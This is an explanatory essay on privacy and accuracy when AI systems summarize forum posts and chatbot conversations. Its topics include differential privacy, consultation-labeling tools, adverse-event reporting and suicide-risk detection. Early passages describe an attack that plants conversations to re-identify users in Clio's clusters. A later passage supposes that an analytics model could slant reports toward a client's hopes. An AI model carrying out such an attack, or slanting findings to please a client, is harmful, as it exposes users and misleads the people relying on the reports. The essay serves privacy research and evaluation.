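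Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to break the protections. They had two weeks, the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the specialists could not re-identify anyone. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description repeated phrases peculiar to that project. The link exposed no user, but Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to copy distinctive wording.

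The company considered whether an attacker might plant conversations, and judged it too difficult to be worth the effort. The attacker would not know in advance which weeks or questions a study would cover. The planted conversations would have to survive random selection from an enormous number of others, end up in the same cluster as the target's, and get past both automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues disagree, because outside researchers know the questions in their own study, and they or their acquaintances could plant conversations to suit those questions. They argue that Anthropic did not consider this combination and that the audit did not cover it. In their view, Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert a very large number of conversations, which they say malicious actors reportedly do routinely. They think an audit is most useful when it assumes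 an attacker stronger than the most likely one.

The Imperial team's audit showed that a skilled reader could not trace the published descriptions back to a user within two weeks. Unlike the attack, the audit did not test what would happen if someone tampered with the data first. It would have been more informative if the team had been allowed to plant conversations on a test system.

Anthropic's reasons are less reassuring for a smaller company. A bank that summarizes all its support chats isn't taking a random sample, and it has far fewer chats than Claude does. Anyone can start a chat with the bank, but an attacker would also have to see the summaries, so the risk is greater if the bank sells or publishes them. Nobody needs such an attack on an open forum, because anyone can read the posts.

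### A mathematical limit

Aggregate numbers can reveal more than a company intends. Anthropic describes a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report leaves out the last category because it is too small, anyone can work out that one user was highly frustrated. Someone who compares reports from before and after a member joined the forum can sometimes work out what that member added.

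*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to the results. It limits how much any one record can change the probability of any report. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A method M is differentially private if, for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible reports,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighboring datasets are identical except for one record. The left side is the probability that the method produces a report in S from one dataset, and the right side limits how far it can exceed the probability for the other dataset. The number e is about 2.718. A small ε (epsilon) means strong privacy, because at ε = 0 and δ = 0 the record would make no difference. δ (delta) is a small allowance added to the limit.

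Suppose an insurer believes there is a 10% chance that a forum member has depression, and then sees a report on the forum made with ε = 1 and δ = 0. The two neighboring datasets differ only in her record, which contains everything the forum holds about her. The record shows that she has depression in one dataset and that she doesn't in the other.

A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. Under the definition, any given report is at most e (about 2.718) times as likely if she has depression as if she doesn't. The insurer's odds can therefore rise to at most 0.111 × 2.718, or about 0.302. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, 0.302 ÷ 1.302, or about 23%. Her record can't push the insurer's belief higher than that, however clever the insurer is and whatever else it knows about her. The report could lower the insurer's belief, but not below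 about 4%.

The result depends on what counts as a neighboring dataset. Liu and colleagues count two datasets as neighbors when one has a record that the other lacks. Changing her record from "depressed" to "not depressed" then takes two steps, removing it and adding another. Each step can multiply the odds by e, so the same ε = 1 allows the insurer's belief to rise to 45%. A company that advertises a value of ε therefore leaves out important information if it doesn't say which definition it uses.

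The calculation also assumes that the insurer can't learn anything about her record from other members' records, but in practice it often can. If the report shows that most people who quit the drug are depressed, and the insurer knows she quit, it may conclude that she is probably depressed. It would reach the same conclusion if she had never posted. Differential privacy is not designed to prevent this, because a report that revealed nothing about people in general would be useless.

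### Summaries made from keywords

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to apply differential privacy to chatbot conversations. Like Clio, it groups conversations by meaning, but it adds noise when choosing the groups' centers. It then adds noise to each group's size and drops groups that appear too small. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample from the group. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. Another model writes the summary from those keywords alone.

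The model that writes the summary is never given a conversation, so it can't repeat someone's details by mistake. The guarantee doesn't depend on any model following privacy instructions. Clio, by contrast, relies on two models to leave out private details and a third to catch their failures.

This protection makes the summaries less complete. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those found by a simplified copy of Clio without formal protection. Urania covered 72.3% of the topics at the weakest privacy setting they tested and 7.8% at the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to about 300. Models rated Urania's summaries better in 62% to 70% of direct comparisons, but when they scored summaries one at a time, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

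The lost topics could matter a great deal to patients. A drug maker may need to know about a side effect that only a dozen forum members mention, but noise strong enough to hide one person can easily hide all twelve. Liu and colleagues could not tell which kinds of conversation their method left out.

Even the strictest setting, whose parts add up to ε = 5, was not very strict. In the insurer's case, it would allow a 10% belief to rise to 94%, even under the more protective definition. That is an upper limit, and real attackers usually learn much less. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with ε = 25, a value so high that the formula guarantees almost no privacy. The attacker was still right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. At ε = 50, the attacker was right every time with Qwen.

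Newer methods lose less information. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions an analyst wants to answer, sorts each conversation into categories that fit those questions, and produces an artificial table with similar statistics. No row in the table belongs to a real person, but an analyst can still use it to find which symptoms tend to occur with which treatments. In tests on WildChat, answers based on these tables were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the best earlier method. An analytics firm could give the drug maker such a table instead of the forum's posts.

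### Protecting a person and not just a post

In November 2026, Google researchers showed that strong privacy settings are possible with enough data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini chatbot. The total ε for all their published statistics was at most 0.04, with δ = 0. At that level, one conversation could barely change the insurer's 10% belief.

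The guarantee covers a single conversation, but people have many. Each additional conversation can multiply the odds again, so the values of ε add up. The limit is ε = 1 for someone with 25 conversations in the data and ε = 4 for someone with 100. Under the more protective definition, ε = 4 would allow a belief to rise from 10% to 86%. Few people are likely to have that many conversations in a random sample, but protection is weakest for those who use a chatbot most, who may also depend on it most.

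A forum makes this problem worse because the firm would analyze every post rather than a sample. The migraine forum averages almost seven posts per member. If the firm protected each post with ε = 1, the limit for a member with seven posts would be ε = 7, and the insurer's belief could rise to 99%. Someone who has posted 200 times about the same illness would have no meaningful guarantee. A single post may reveal little, and the chemistry teacher became identifiable only when someone combined several of her posts.

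The firm should therefore treat everything a member has written as one record, so that neighboring datasets differ by everything one person has written. Liu and colleagues call this user-level privacy and describe it as an open problem for their system. It is difficult because one person can affect the results in many places, and hiding all those effects takes more noise. Chen and colleagues also define their guarantee for a single record, so the same problem arises if that record is a post.

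A simple study could avoid some of this by counting each member only once. The firm could combine each member's posts, choose the member's main reason for quitting the drug, and add noise to the totals. That would also stop a few prolific members from making their complaint look common. It would lose some detail, because people often quit for more than one reason. It would not fully protect people with several accounts, or people such as the impatient husband, whose details may appear in other members' posts as well as his wife's.

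None of these methods protects the speakers from the firm. Differential privacy covers what the firm releases, but the firm still holds 40,000 posts that it could leak, sell or match to names. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about storing conversations in one place and sending them to outside companies' models. The firm should delete its copy once it has checked the report, and the contract should forbid the drug maker from asking for the posts later.

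### Harm to people the report never names

Suppose the firm does all this, and the drug maker receives a report that nobody could trace to any member. If the report shows that fear of the next attack keeps people on the drug, the drug maker can still run advertisements that play on that fear without knowing which members are afraid.

Other clients could use group findings in similar ways. An insurer that learns from the forum that people with frequent migraines often miss work could, where the law allows it, charge everyone with the diagnosis more for disability cover. An employer could become reluctant to hire them. Such decisions also affect people who rarely have attacks and never visited the forum, and they have no way of knowing that its posts influenced the decision.

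Chatbot users may also fall silent, as forum members do when they learn that a company is studying them. Mehta warns that summaries of stigmatized topics, even without identifiers, may stop people from asking an AI about addiction, domestic violence or their mental health.

Anthropic does not count conclusions about anonymous groups as a privacy harm unless the group is so small that belonging to it exposes someone. Its example is the finding that some Claude users are looking for a new job, which is true of millions of people and reveals nothing about any one of them. Anthropic leaves other concerns about groups to the design and approval of each study. This definition of privacy is reasonable, and blocking all such findings would also block research on side effects. But a report can meet it and still help a client take advantage of the people the report describes. The firm has to address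 that risk when it agrees on the research question, because adding noise to a finding about fear can't make it safe without also making it useless.

Opting out doesn't help with this kind of harm either. Differential privacy makes a given report almost as likely without any one member's posts as with them, so withdrawing one member's posts barely changes what the drug maker learns.

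## Does the summary say what the people analyzed meant?

A member who gains little by withdrawing her posts can still benefit if the report is right about what members said. The drug maker will make decisions in the name of "patients", and those decisions will affect her. If she blamed the drug for her nausea but the report attributes it to migraine, the company may leave the dose as it is, and its sales staff may tell her doctor that patients tolerate the drug well. Members rarely see such reports, so they usually can't correct the mistake.

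People who answer a public consultation have an even clearer interest in accuracy, because they write to influence a decision. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), and some draw more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator, a government team, built an AI tool called Consult to sort the responses.

Forum members didn't ask anyone to represent them, and they would be better off if a company that wants to exploit their fears misunderstood them. But a company that wants to make the drug easier to take will fail if it mistakenly thinks their main complaint is the price.

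A report can go wrong because of who posts, which posts the firm selects, how the model labels them, or what the summary leaves out.

### Who posts, and which posts the client uses

Members for whom the migraine drug works have less reason to visit the forum, and someone in the middle of a severe attack may not be able to look at a screen. The forum could therefore make the drug look worse than it is while hiding some of the people the drug fails most badly. *Best practices for the collection and analysis of patient experience data* (2026), written largely by staff of drug companies and a listening firm, acknowledges that patients may be unable or unwilling to post, and that they share what matters to them at that moment. It also points out that forums have an advantage over surveys because people can raise whatever they like, often soon after it happened, instead of only answering set questions.

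No model can recover the views of people who wrote nothing, but the firm can avoid claiming to speak for them. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes internal guidance that encourages UK officials to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt". An exact percentage would suggest more than the department knows, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and whoever sorts the answers makes mistakes.

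The firm then selects from what people did write. If it searches the migraine forum for the drug's brand name, it will miss members who call the drug "the new injection" or who announce in a general thread that they have given up on treatment. Those omissions are accidental, but a client can also skew the selection deliberately.

In June 2025, Reddit launched an advertising product called Conversation Summary Add-ons alongside Reddit Insights. It let brands display positive user posts, or summaries of users' sentiment, below their ads, Axios reported. Social Media Today quoted Reddit describing the material as "positive content from Reddit users". The electric car maker Lucid was an early customer. Reddit said the add-ons raised ads' click-through rate by 19% in early tests, according to *Reddit unveils social listening tool and conversation add-ons* (Adegbola, 2025). A very similar product,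 Redditor Highlights, became generally available in June 2026, Axios reported.

Such an ad can give a false impression even if every comment in it is genuine. Suppose a migraine forum member writes that she has had her first month in ten years without an attack, then writes three weeks later that she has stopped the treatment because of nausea. An ad that used only the first post would quote her accurately but misrepresent her experience. Readers expect ads to be one-sided, so this would mislead them less than the same omission in a research report. But her comment persuades people largely because she wrote it as a fellow patient with nothing to sell.

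Reddit selects differently when shoppers are the audience. Its Reddit Reviews feature summarizes discussions of about 10,000 products, with users' sentiment, comparisons and links to the original threads. Businesses can't pay for placement, according to *Reddit Reviews want to turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews* (Oberoi, 2026). Shoppers need the complaints as much as the praise, so leaving out the complaints would make the feature less useful.

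### How well AI tools label responses

Governments have published more detailed tests of AI labeling than most marketing firms have reason to publish. Consult first groups the responses to a question into themes. The officials running the consultation then edit the list of themes, and a language model labels each response with themes from the edited list. CAT, which the Department for Transport built with the Alan Turing Institute, works similarly.

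The evaluators of both tools measured agreement with people by an *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A person would label the forum post "it did nothing for me and it cost a fortune" as "no effect" and "cost". If the model chooses only "cost", its one label is right, so precision is 1, but it found only half of the right labels, so recall is 0.5. The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, which looks like a partial success even though the model missed the more important label, "no effect".

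*Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) gives an average score of 0.76 for Consult's first live test, on Scottish plans to regulate cosmetic procedures. In a later, larger test on the UK government's plans to reform disability benefits, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

| Tool and responses | What the evaluators compared its labels with | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Reviewers' corrections of its labels | 0.76 |
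| Consult, disability benefits | Reviewers' corrections of its labels | 0.816 |
| CAT, live consultations | Reviewers' corrections of its labels | 0.93 |
| CAT, test data | Labels that people chose without seeing CAT's | 0.75 |

When two reviewers checked the same responses on disability benefits, their labels matched each other less well (0.710) than Consult's matched a single reviewer's. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process. But the reviewers all started from Consult's labels and spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. Two people who separately edit the same set of labels will usually each stay closer to the original labels than to each other's, even if the originals are mediocre.

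CAT's score fell from 0.93 to 0.75 when people did the labeling without seeing the tool's answers first. The two tests used different responses, so seeing the answers first may not explain the whole gap, but 0.75 is the better guide to how the tool performs unaided. When CAT looked for themes without human help, it found 124 of the 165 that people had identified. Half of the themes it proposed matched none of theirs, though some of those may have been real themes that the people had missed.

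Consult did worst on the responses most like forum posts, which a campaign website had collected by asking questions such as how losing a disability benefit would affect someone's life. In the first round, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two sets of reviewers, who scored only about 0.48 against each other. Descriptions of people's lives are evidently harder to sort than comments on a proposal, for humans as well as for models. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, the score rose to about 0.86. Experts may have revised the themes between rounds. Because the second round didn't compare reviewers with each other, the higher score doesn't show that the answers had become easier to interpret.

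The Incubator for AI argued that officials care less about exact counts than about which themes are most common, and Consult did well at ranking themes. When reviewers corrected its labels, themes moved by half a place in the ranking on average. But this check left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. On the migraine forum, a similar rule applied to members would exclude any complaint shared by fewer than 300 people. A drug maker could rank the common complaints correctly and still miss a serious side effect that few members reported.

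### Whose words a model misreads

A drug maker can still compare groups of patients if a model misses complaints equally often in every group. But when the model misses complaints more often from people writing in a second language, the drug will seem to cause those people fewer problems than it does.

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found that the models' mistakes in labeling interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh varied with the characteristics of the person speaking. Simpler models that the researchers trained on careful human labels made fewer errors and were less biased. According to the Department for Transport, a later version of the paper found no consistent pattern as to which groups fared worse. That makes the problem harder to correct, because a firm can't know in advance whose speech its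 model will mislabel.

Dialect can also affect how a model judges the writer. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, sentenced those speakers to death more often. The study covered models up to GPT-4, which is now old, and the models were judging people rather than sorting complaints. It is most relevant to firms that ask a model to infer a speaker's education, income or reliability.

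Tests of the newer government tools are more encouraging. Consult scored 0.819 on responses from people who reported a health condition or disability and 0.815 on responses from people who reported none. Reviewers found that the list of themes failed to cover about 4.4% of responses from each group. CAT, which uses Google's Gemini models, showed no meaningful loss of accuracy for people who spoke English as an additional language.

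CAT's evaluators recruited their respondents through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, so most were probably comfortable with written English. Only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, which is too few to analyze. The people who produced the reference labels may also have misread some groups, and a model that made the same mistakes would have scored well.

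Communities have their own ways of judging a situation, and a model may not share them. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models with r/relationship_advice, a subreddit where people ask strangers for advice about their relationships and readers vote on the answers. The models first sorted 11,565 posts into 70 categories. All four chose the same category for only 17.8% of the posts.

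In one post, a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups wrote that her boyfriend insisted she spend every weekend with his family. One model labeled this a violation of boundaries, while the others labeled it unequal effort, family disapproval or family conflict. The top commenter told her to run. On the migraine forum, a post about a neurologist who says the side effects are imaginary could be labeled "dismissed by doctor" or "communication with doctor". A drug maker that reads the second label may respond with a leaflet on how to talk to a neurologist.

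The models also gave their own advice on each post, and van Nuenen scored how strongly their wording and the community's favored leaving the partner. The models favored leaving less strongly, and the gap was widest where the community was surest. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments favored leaving, the top comments averaged 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. The gap remained on 891 posts that all four models had classed as harmful, where the community scored 0.64 and the models 0.39, so uncertainty about what was going on doesn't explain it.

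The subreddit's votes reward blunt and confident answers, so its advice isn't necessarily right, and van Nuenen doesn't treat it as a standard of good advice. A model that is reluctant to tell someone to leave might still accurately report other people who do, but it could also soften their words in the same way when it summarizes them. If migraine forum members are telling each other to stop the drug immediately, a report that "members discuss concerns about continuing treatment" leaves out the most important part of what they said.

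### What the summary leaves out

Correct labels don't guarantee a good summary. Nair, Hartung and colleagues tested Google's Flan-T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on posts from breast cancer forums (*Summarizing Online Patient Conversations Using Generative Language Models*). They grouped the posts by symptom or treatment, and one of them wrote a reference summary for each group, spending about three and a half hours on each. They then compared the models' summaries with 124 of the reference summaries.

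The study used two kinds of automatic measure. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference summary. BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meanings, so a summary can score well with different wording. GPT-3.5 did best on most measures, scoring 0.4% to 79.8% higher than the other methods. But on the version of ROUGE that counts pairs of consecutive words, it scored lower than a method that pasted the posts together without summarizing them. On BERTScore it scored only 2.8 points higher than that method. Giving the models examples or hints made little difference in most cases.

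These measures don't show whether a summary left out a minor detail or a danger. The researchers printed the summaries for two topics, chosen because they had some of the highest ROUGE scores. For the chemotherapy drug carboplatin, the human summary listed hair loss and heart damage among the side effects. None of GPT-3.5's three summaries mentioned heart damage, though all three mentioned hearing loss and tinnitus, which the human summary did not. For tumors, the human summary described severe pain, fluid retention and broken vertebrae. The three machine summaries covered size, stage and treatment, but not pain.

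Nair and colleagues nonetheless judged that the summaries covered the most important points. Five of the eight authors, including the one who wrote the reference summaries, worked for Semalytix, a company that analyzes patients' posts. GPT-3.5 was outdated when the study appeared in 2025. Current models would probably do better, and they can take in far more text. The researchers had to cut the posts on each topic to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so a model may have left out heart damage because it never received the post that mentioned it. But a firm that checks a newer model with the same measures could still miss an omission this serious.

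The equivalent on the migraine forum would be to write that members "report mixed experiences with tolerability". That summary could be true of every post in the group and still omit that several people had stopped driving because the drug made them dizzy.

### Can a client's wishes tilt the result?

An analytics firm wants its client to come back, and it may tell the model who the client is and what the client hopes to find. A model designed to be helpful could then give more space to findings the client would like. The tests of Consult, CAT and the breast cancer summaries didn't check for this.

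Instructions can change a model's output even when the posts stay the same. CAT's developers found that minor changes to their instructions altered its results. When van Nuenen told the models to answer as a member of the subreddit would, the gap between their advice on leaving and the community's shrank by 38%. This evidence is indirect, since neither finding shows that a model would favor a client.

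The analytics firm could test this by running the same posts with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one with an added sentence saying that the drug maker hopes to show that side effects are mild, and comparing how often the reports mention nausea. It would need to run each version several times, because a model's output varies even with the same instructions, but each run would be cheap.

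A client can also skew the result by changing the list of themes, even if the model is unbiased. CAT's reviewers could remove themes they considered unimportant for policy. This keeps irrelevant material out of the analysis, but it also lets the department that proposed a policy decide which objections to count. If a drug maker removed "nausea" from the list because it already knew about the problem, its report would show no complaints of nausea.

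### How to check a report

The most useful check is for people to label a random sample of posts before they see the model's labels. Two people should do this separately, because otherwise the firm can't tell the model's mistakes from ordinary disagreement between people. They should also read some of the posts that the model discarded as irrelevant, which is where posts from the members who wrote "the new injection" would be.

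Random samples usually catch common complaints but often miss rare ones. Suppose 300 of the forum's 6,000 members share a complaint. A reviewer who reads everything written by about 60 randomly chosen members has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 12 members share it, the reviewer would need to read about 1,325 members for the same chance. Those members wrote nearly 9,000 posts, which would take some 47 hours to read at the speed of Consult's reviewers. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends reading 100 to 200 responses to draw up a list of themes. Even reading everything from 200 members would give only a one in three chance of including any of the 12.

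A model that processes every post is more likely to find rare complaints than a team that reads a sample. CAT looks for rare themes that could matter to a decision, and reviewers then check them. The migraine firm could do the same and give rare complaints their own section, so that a ranking by frequency doesn't bury them. Reporting rare complaints conflicts with the privacy protections that drop small groups. The firm can often resolve this by describing the complaint in general terms, without quotations or details about the people. If the symptom is so unusual that it would identify someone, the firm could report only that it withheld a rare complaint, and suggest that the drug maker ask volunteers about side effects of that kind.

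Firms should also be careful about how they express uncertainty. CAT gives a range for how common each theme is, but the range reflects only how much the figure would vary with a different sample of responses. If the model consistently mistakes sarcastic praise for real praise, the range can be narrow even though the figure is wrong. The developers had hoped to use the model's own confidence to flag doubtful labels, but the model was almost as confident in the labels that reviewers rejected as in those they accepted.

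Forum members could catch mistakes that outside reviewers would miss. The firm could post a draft of its findings on the forum and ask members whether it is accurate. They would know that "the new injection" means the drug being studied, or that a popular thread about quitting was a joke. Only current members would answer, and a few determined ones could push the report toward their own view, so the firm should treat the comments as evidence, not as a vote. It should pass serious objections to the drug maker even when it disagrees with them.

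A drug maker will often refuse to show members the draft, because its competitors could read it too. It could instead show the findings in confidence to the moderators and a few paid members, though they may not share the views of members who post rarely. Either way, it could keep its plans private, since members only need to see what the report says about them.

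## Who must act when a post shows danger?

A report for the drug maker takes weeks to prepare and check, but some posts need a response sooner. One member of the migraine forum may describe a reaction that no doctor has linked to the drug. Another may write that she would rather die than have one more attack. The analytics firm could learn about either danger before anyone who can act on it.

Regulators have detailed rules about drug reactions, but those rules do little for a member who may be suicidal, so the firm needs its own plan for her.

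### What a drug company must report

An *adverse event* is a harmful medical occurrence in a patient who has taken a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. For drugs already on sale, companies follow an international standard, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration issued it as final guidance the same month, according to PolicyRisk's *Updated ICH Guidance for Postapproval Drug Safety Reporting* (2026). National rules set many of the details.

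A drug company must regularly check its own websites, but it doesn't have to search sites it doesn't run. It isn't responsible for an independent patient forum, even if it has donated money to the owner, as long as it doesn't control what appears there. If the company decides to analyze the forum, however, it must document the study's purpose, sources, period and method, and how it will handle any adverse events, because the guideline lists social listening as a form of organized data collection. It doesn't have to look for these events beyond the review it planned, but it must record and assess those it finds. An employee who happens to see a side effect mentioned while visiting a forum to answer a business question can't ignore it either.

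A drug maker has 15 calendar days to report a case that is both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if, for example, it kills someone, threatens their life, puts them in the hospital or disables them. It is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it or describes something milder. The 15 days begin when the drug maker or a contractor has enough information to see that the case qualifies, so the drug maker can't gain time by waiting for the analytics firm's final report. If the firm finds a member who collapsed after a dose and spent a week in the hospital, it has to pass the case on quickly, and the drug maker remains responsible if the firm forgets. It is less clear whether a model's label on a post starts the 15 days before any person has read it, so a firm that leaves thousands of labels unread for a month is taking a risk.

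These rules give drug makers a reason not to read the forum, because a company that never reads it has nothing to report. A company interested only in price could tell the model to discard everything else. That may not work, because companies should review everything they receive in market research for adverse events. Market research includes studies that collect patients' views for marketing, and a study of why people quit a drug, ordered by a company that wants to sell more of it, fits that description well.

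The duty to report benefits patients because many people, like those interviewed in York, never tell a regulator about their side effects. A forum post may be the only record of some reactions outside the patient's home.

### Identifiable without a name

A valid report needs at least four things: an adverse event, a drug that may have caused it, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter, meaning the person who supplied the facts. "Identifiable" here means only that the company has evidence that a real person exists. For the patient, an age group, sex or initials will do. A username alone is not enough, because anyone can invent one.

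This still conflicts with the protections that make aggregate reports safe. "Twenty members felt dizzy" is not a valid case, since it can't be tied to a particular patient. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, companies should also keep the reporter's own words and write a full account of the patient's history, other illnesses and treatment. Such an account could let a colleague recognize the chemistry teacher with twins who ran a marathon, and a search for her exact words could lead to everything else she has posted.

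The firm can reduce the conflict by separating the two kinds of output. The drug maker's safety staff could receive "woman in her forties, dizzy from the second week, stopped driving", along with her description of the dizziness. They don't need her job, her city or the marathon, and the marketing department that ordered the study needs none of these details. If a dozen members gave up driving, the drug maker may also have to tell regulators about the pattern, even if no single post contains enough for a valid case.

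Following up is harder to do discreetly. Companies are supposed to look for missing facts, especially in serious cases, and the obvious way to find them is to message the member. Under the guideline, companies should be cautious about this when the original message was private. Even after a public post, the member would learn from the drug maker's question that the company has been analyzing the forum. Pregnancy is especially delicate, because companies are expected to follow up on reports that a fetus may have been exposed to a drug and to ask about the baby's health. A member who has told only the forum that she is pregnant might be horrified to hear from the manufacturer. A moderator could instead pass on an invitation to contact the company, which she would be free to ignore.

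Mislabeling can also keep a case from reaching regulators. A company should report an event found through social listening only if the patient or the company thinks it at least reasonably possible that the drug caused it. If the model attributes a member's nausea to migraine, the company may never learn that she suspected the drug.

Sometimes a single post shows danger both to the person who wrote it and to other patients. If a member writes that she has become suicidal since starting the drug, the drug maker may have to report a serious adverse event to the regulator. The report could protect later patients, but it may arrive two weeks after she posted, with no name and no way to reach her.

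### Samaritans Radar

In 2014 the British charity Samaritans, best known for its helpline, tried to get help to people like her faster. On October 29 it launched Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter plug-in. Anyone could sign up to have it monitor the accounts they followed. When a tweet contained a phrase from a list of phrases that suggested distress, the subscriber got an email with a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. Radar was meant to give people a second chance to see a friend's cry for help.

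Nobody told people that Radar was monitoring their tweets. Many of the objections came from Twitter users with mental health problems, who said that people would censor themselves and lose a place where they found support. A petition quoted in the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* pointed out that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to find out when their targets were at their lowest. Anyone could follow a public account, so an alert might go to a close friend or an abusive former partner.

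Samaritans suspended Radar on November 7, nine days after launching it, and apologized a week later. It closed the plug-in permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data. Its chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, conceded that Radar "was not the right online tool", according to Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently*.

Samaritans had argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The UK's data protection regulator disagreed in a letter that Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full. The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law. People take an email from Samaritans seriously, so a tweet means something different once the charity has flagged it. Samaritans had also stored the flagged tweets and kept a count of the alerts each account had set off. The regulator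 noted that most of the people who tested Radar before the launch had some connection to the project. It cited media figures suggesting that only 4% of alerts were genuine, and questioned whether a system with so many false alarms could be fair to the people it flagged.

The regulator had received no complaint showing that Radar had harmed anyone, though it ran for only nine days. There is also no good evidence of how many people it helped. Critics objected to the secrecy and to who received the alerts as much as to the detector's errors, so a more accurate detector would have answered only some of their objections.

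### How well models detect suicide risk

Language models can detect danger better than a list of phrases because they can consider context. On a migraine forum, "this headache is killing me" is rarely a sign of suicide risk, but "I've given the cat to my sister" might be. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites research in which models performed well at detecting suicidal thoughts and plans, and improved when researchers gave them examples or additional training.

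The scores are still far from perfect. *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) describes a specialized system that tries to predict how a person's risk will change over a series of posts, based on both what protects them and what endangers them. Its F-score on a large dataset was 0.686. The researchers also found that general language models tended to rate moderate risks as high. That may be the safer mistake for a clinician deciding whom to call first, but it produces many unnecessary alarms when nobody has asked for help.

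Depression is easier to detect, since people often describe it openly. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), an open model with no special training, which researchers could run on their own computers, reached an F1 score of 0.75 on labeled posts, compared with 0.80 for a model trained for the task. The researchers then applied their system to 469,692 Reddit posts, but they recommend it only as a first filter to support a clinician's judgment. Newer models may well do better than any of these, but a firm can't work out from a test score alone how many of its alarms will be right, because that also depends on how rare real danger is.

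### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose 200 of the migraine forum's 40,000 posts show real danger. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest is probably better than those in the published studies. The firm would get these results:

| | Posts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| No danger | 39,800 | 796 | 39,004 |
| Total | 40,000 | 976 | 39,024 |

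Only 180 of the 976 alarms, or about 18%, would be right. Harmless posts outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are dangerous posts. To make half the alarms right without missing more people, the firm would have to cut that rate to about 0.45%.

A weaker detector would raise too many false alarms to be useful here. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that won a research competition by identifying at-risk adolescents from recordings of their speech with 74% accuracy. If a detector for posts were right 74% of the time about both dangerous and harmless posts, then among 40,000 posts, 200 of them dangerous, it would flag 148 correctly and 10,348 wrongly, so only about one alarm in 71 would be right.

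A second check would make the alarms more reliable. If a reviewer kept 90% of the correct alarms and threw out 90% of the false ones, 162 correct alarms and about 80 false ones would remain, so two in three would be right. However, the reviewer would miss another 18 posts that showed danger. Careful human review is also feasible. At five minutes each, 976 posts would take about 81 hours, and if the 40,000 posts had arrived over a year, the reviewer would see fewer than three alarms a day.

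But many of the posts in the migraine project are old. If the firm flags a post from 2019, the member who wrote it may have since recovered or died. Flagging old posts is unlikely to save anyone, and an unexpected message could remind someone of a very painful time. Checking posts for danger makes much more sense for a firm that monitors new posts every day than for one that analyzes an archive once.

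### What each mistake costs

Someone could die if a post is missed. But if the firm stays silent, the member is no worse off than if there had been no study, and other members can still see the post and answer it. The firm becomes more responsible if people start to rely on it. Moderators may read less carefully if they believe a model is checking every thread.

If each of the 796 false alarms concerned a different member, they would affect about 13% of the forum's members. The harm depends mostly on how people respond to an alarm. A reviewer who reads a post and dismisses it does little damage, but a police officer who visits the home can frighten a family and reveal to a husband what his wife writes online. A bank's false alarm about a customer may also stay on file.

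Even a correct alarm can do harm if it reaches the wrong person, as Radar's critics saw, or drives the member off the forum.

A false report of a side effect harms the speaker much less than a false report of suicide risk. A doubtful case adds noise to a regulator's database, but nobody visits the patient's home because of it. The firm can therefore pass on uncertain drug reactions, provided it removes unnecessary details, but it should be much more careful before telling anyone that a member may be suicidal.

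### Who could respond

Several parties could act on an alarm, and they differ in what they know about the member and what she would expect of them.

| Who | What they can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics firm | Review the post soon after the model flags it | Has no relationship with the member and knows only a pseudonym |
| Drug maker | Report a possible reaction to its drug | Has a commercial interest and no need to know who is suicidal |
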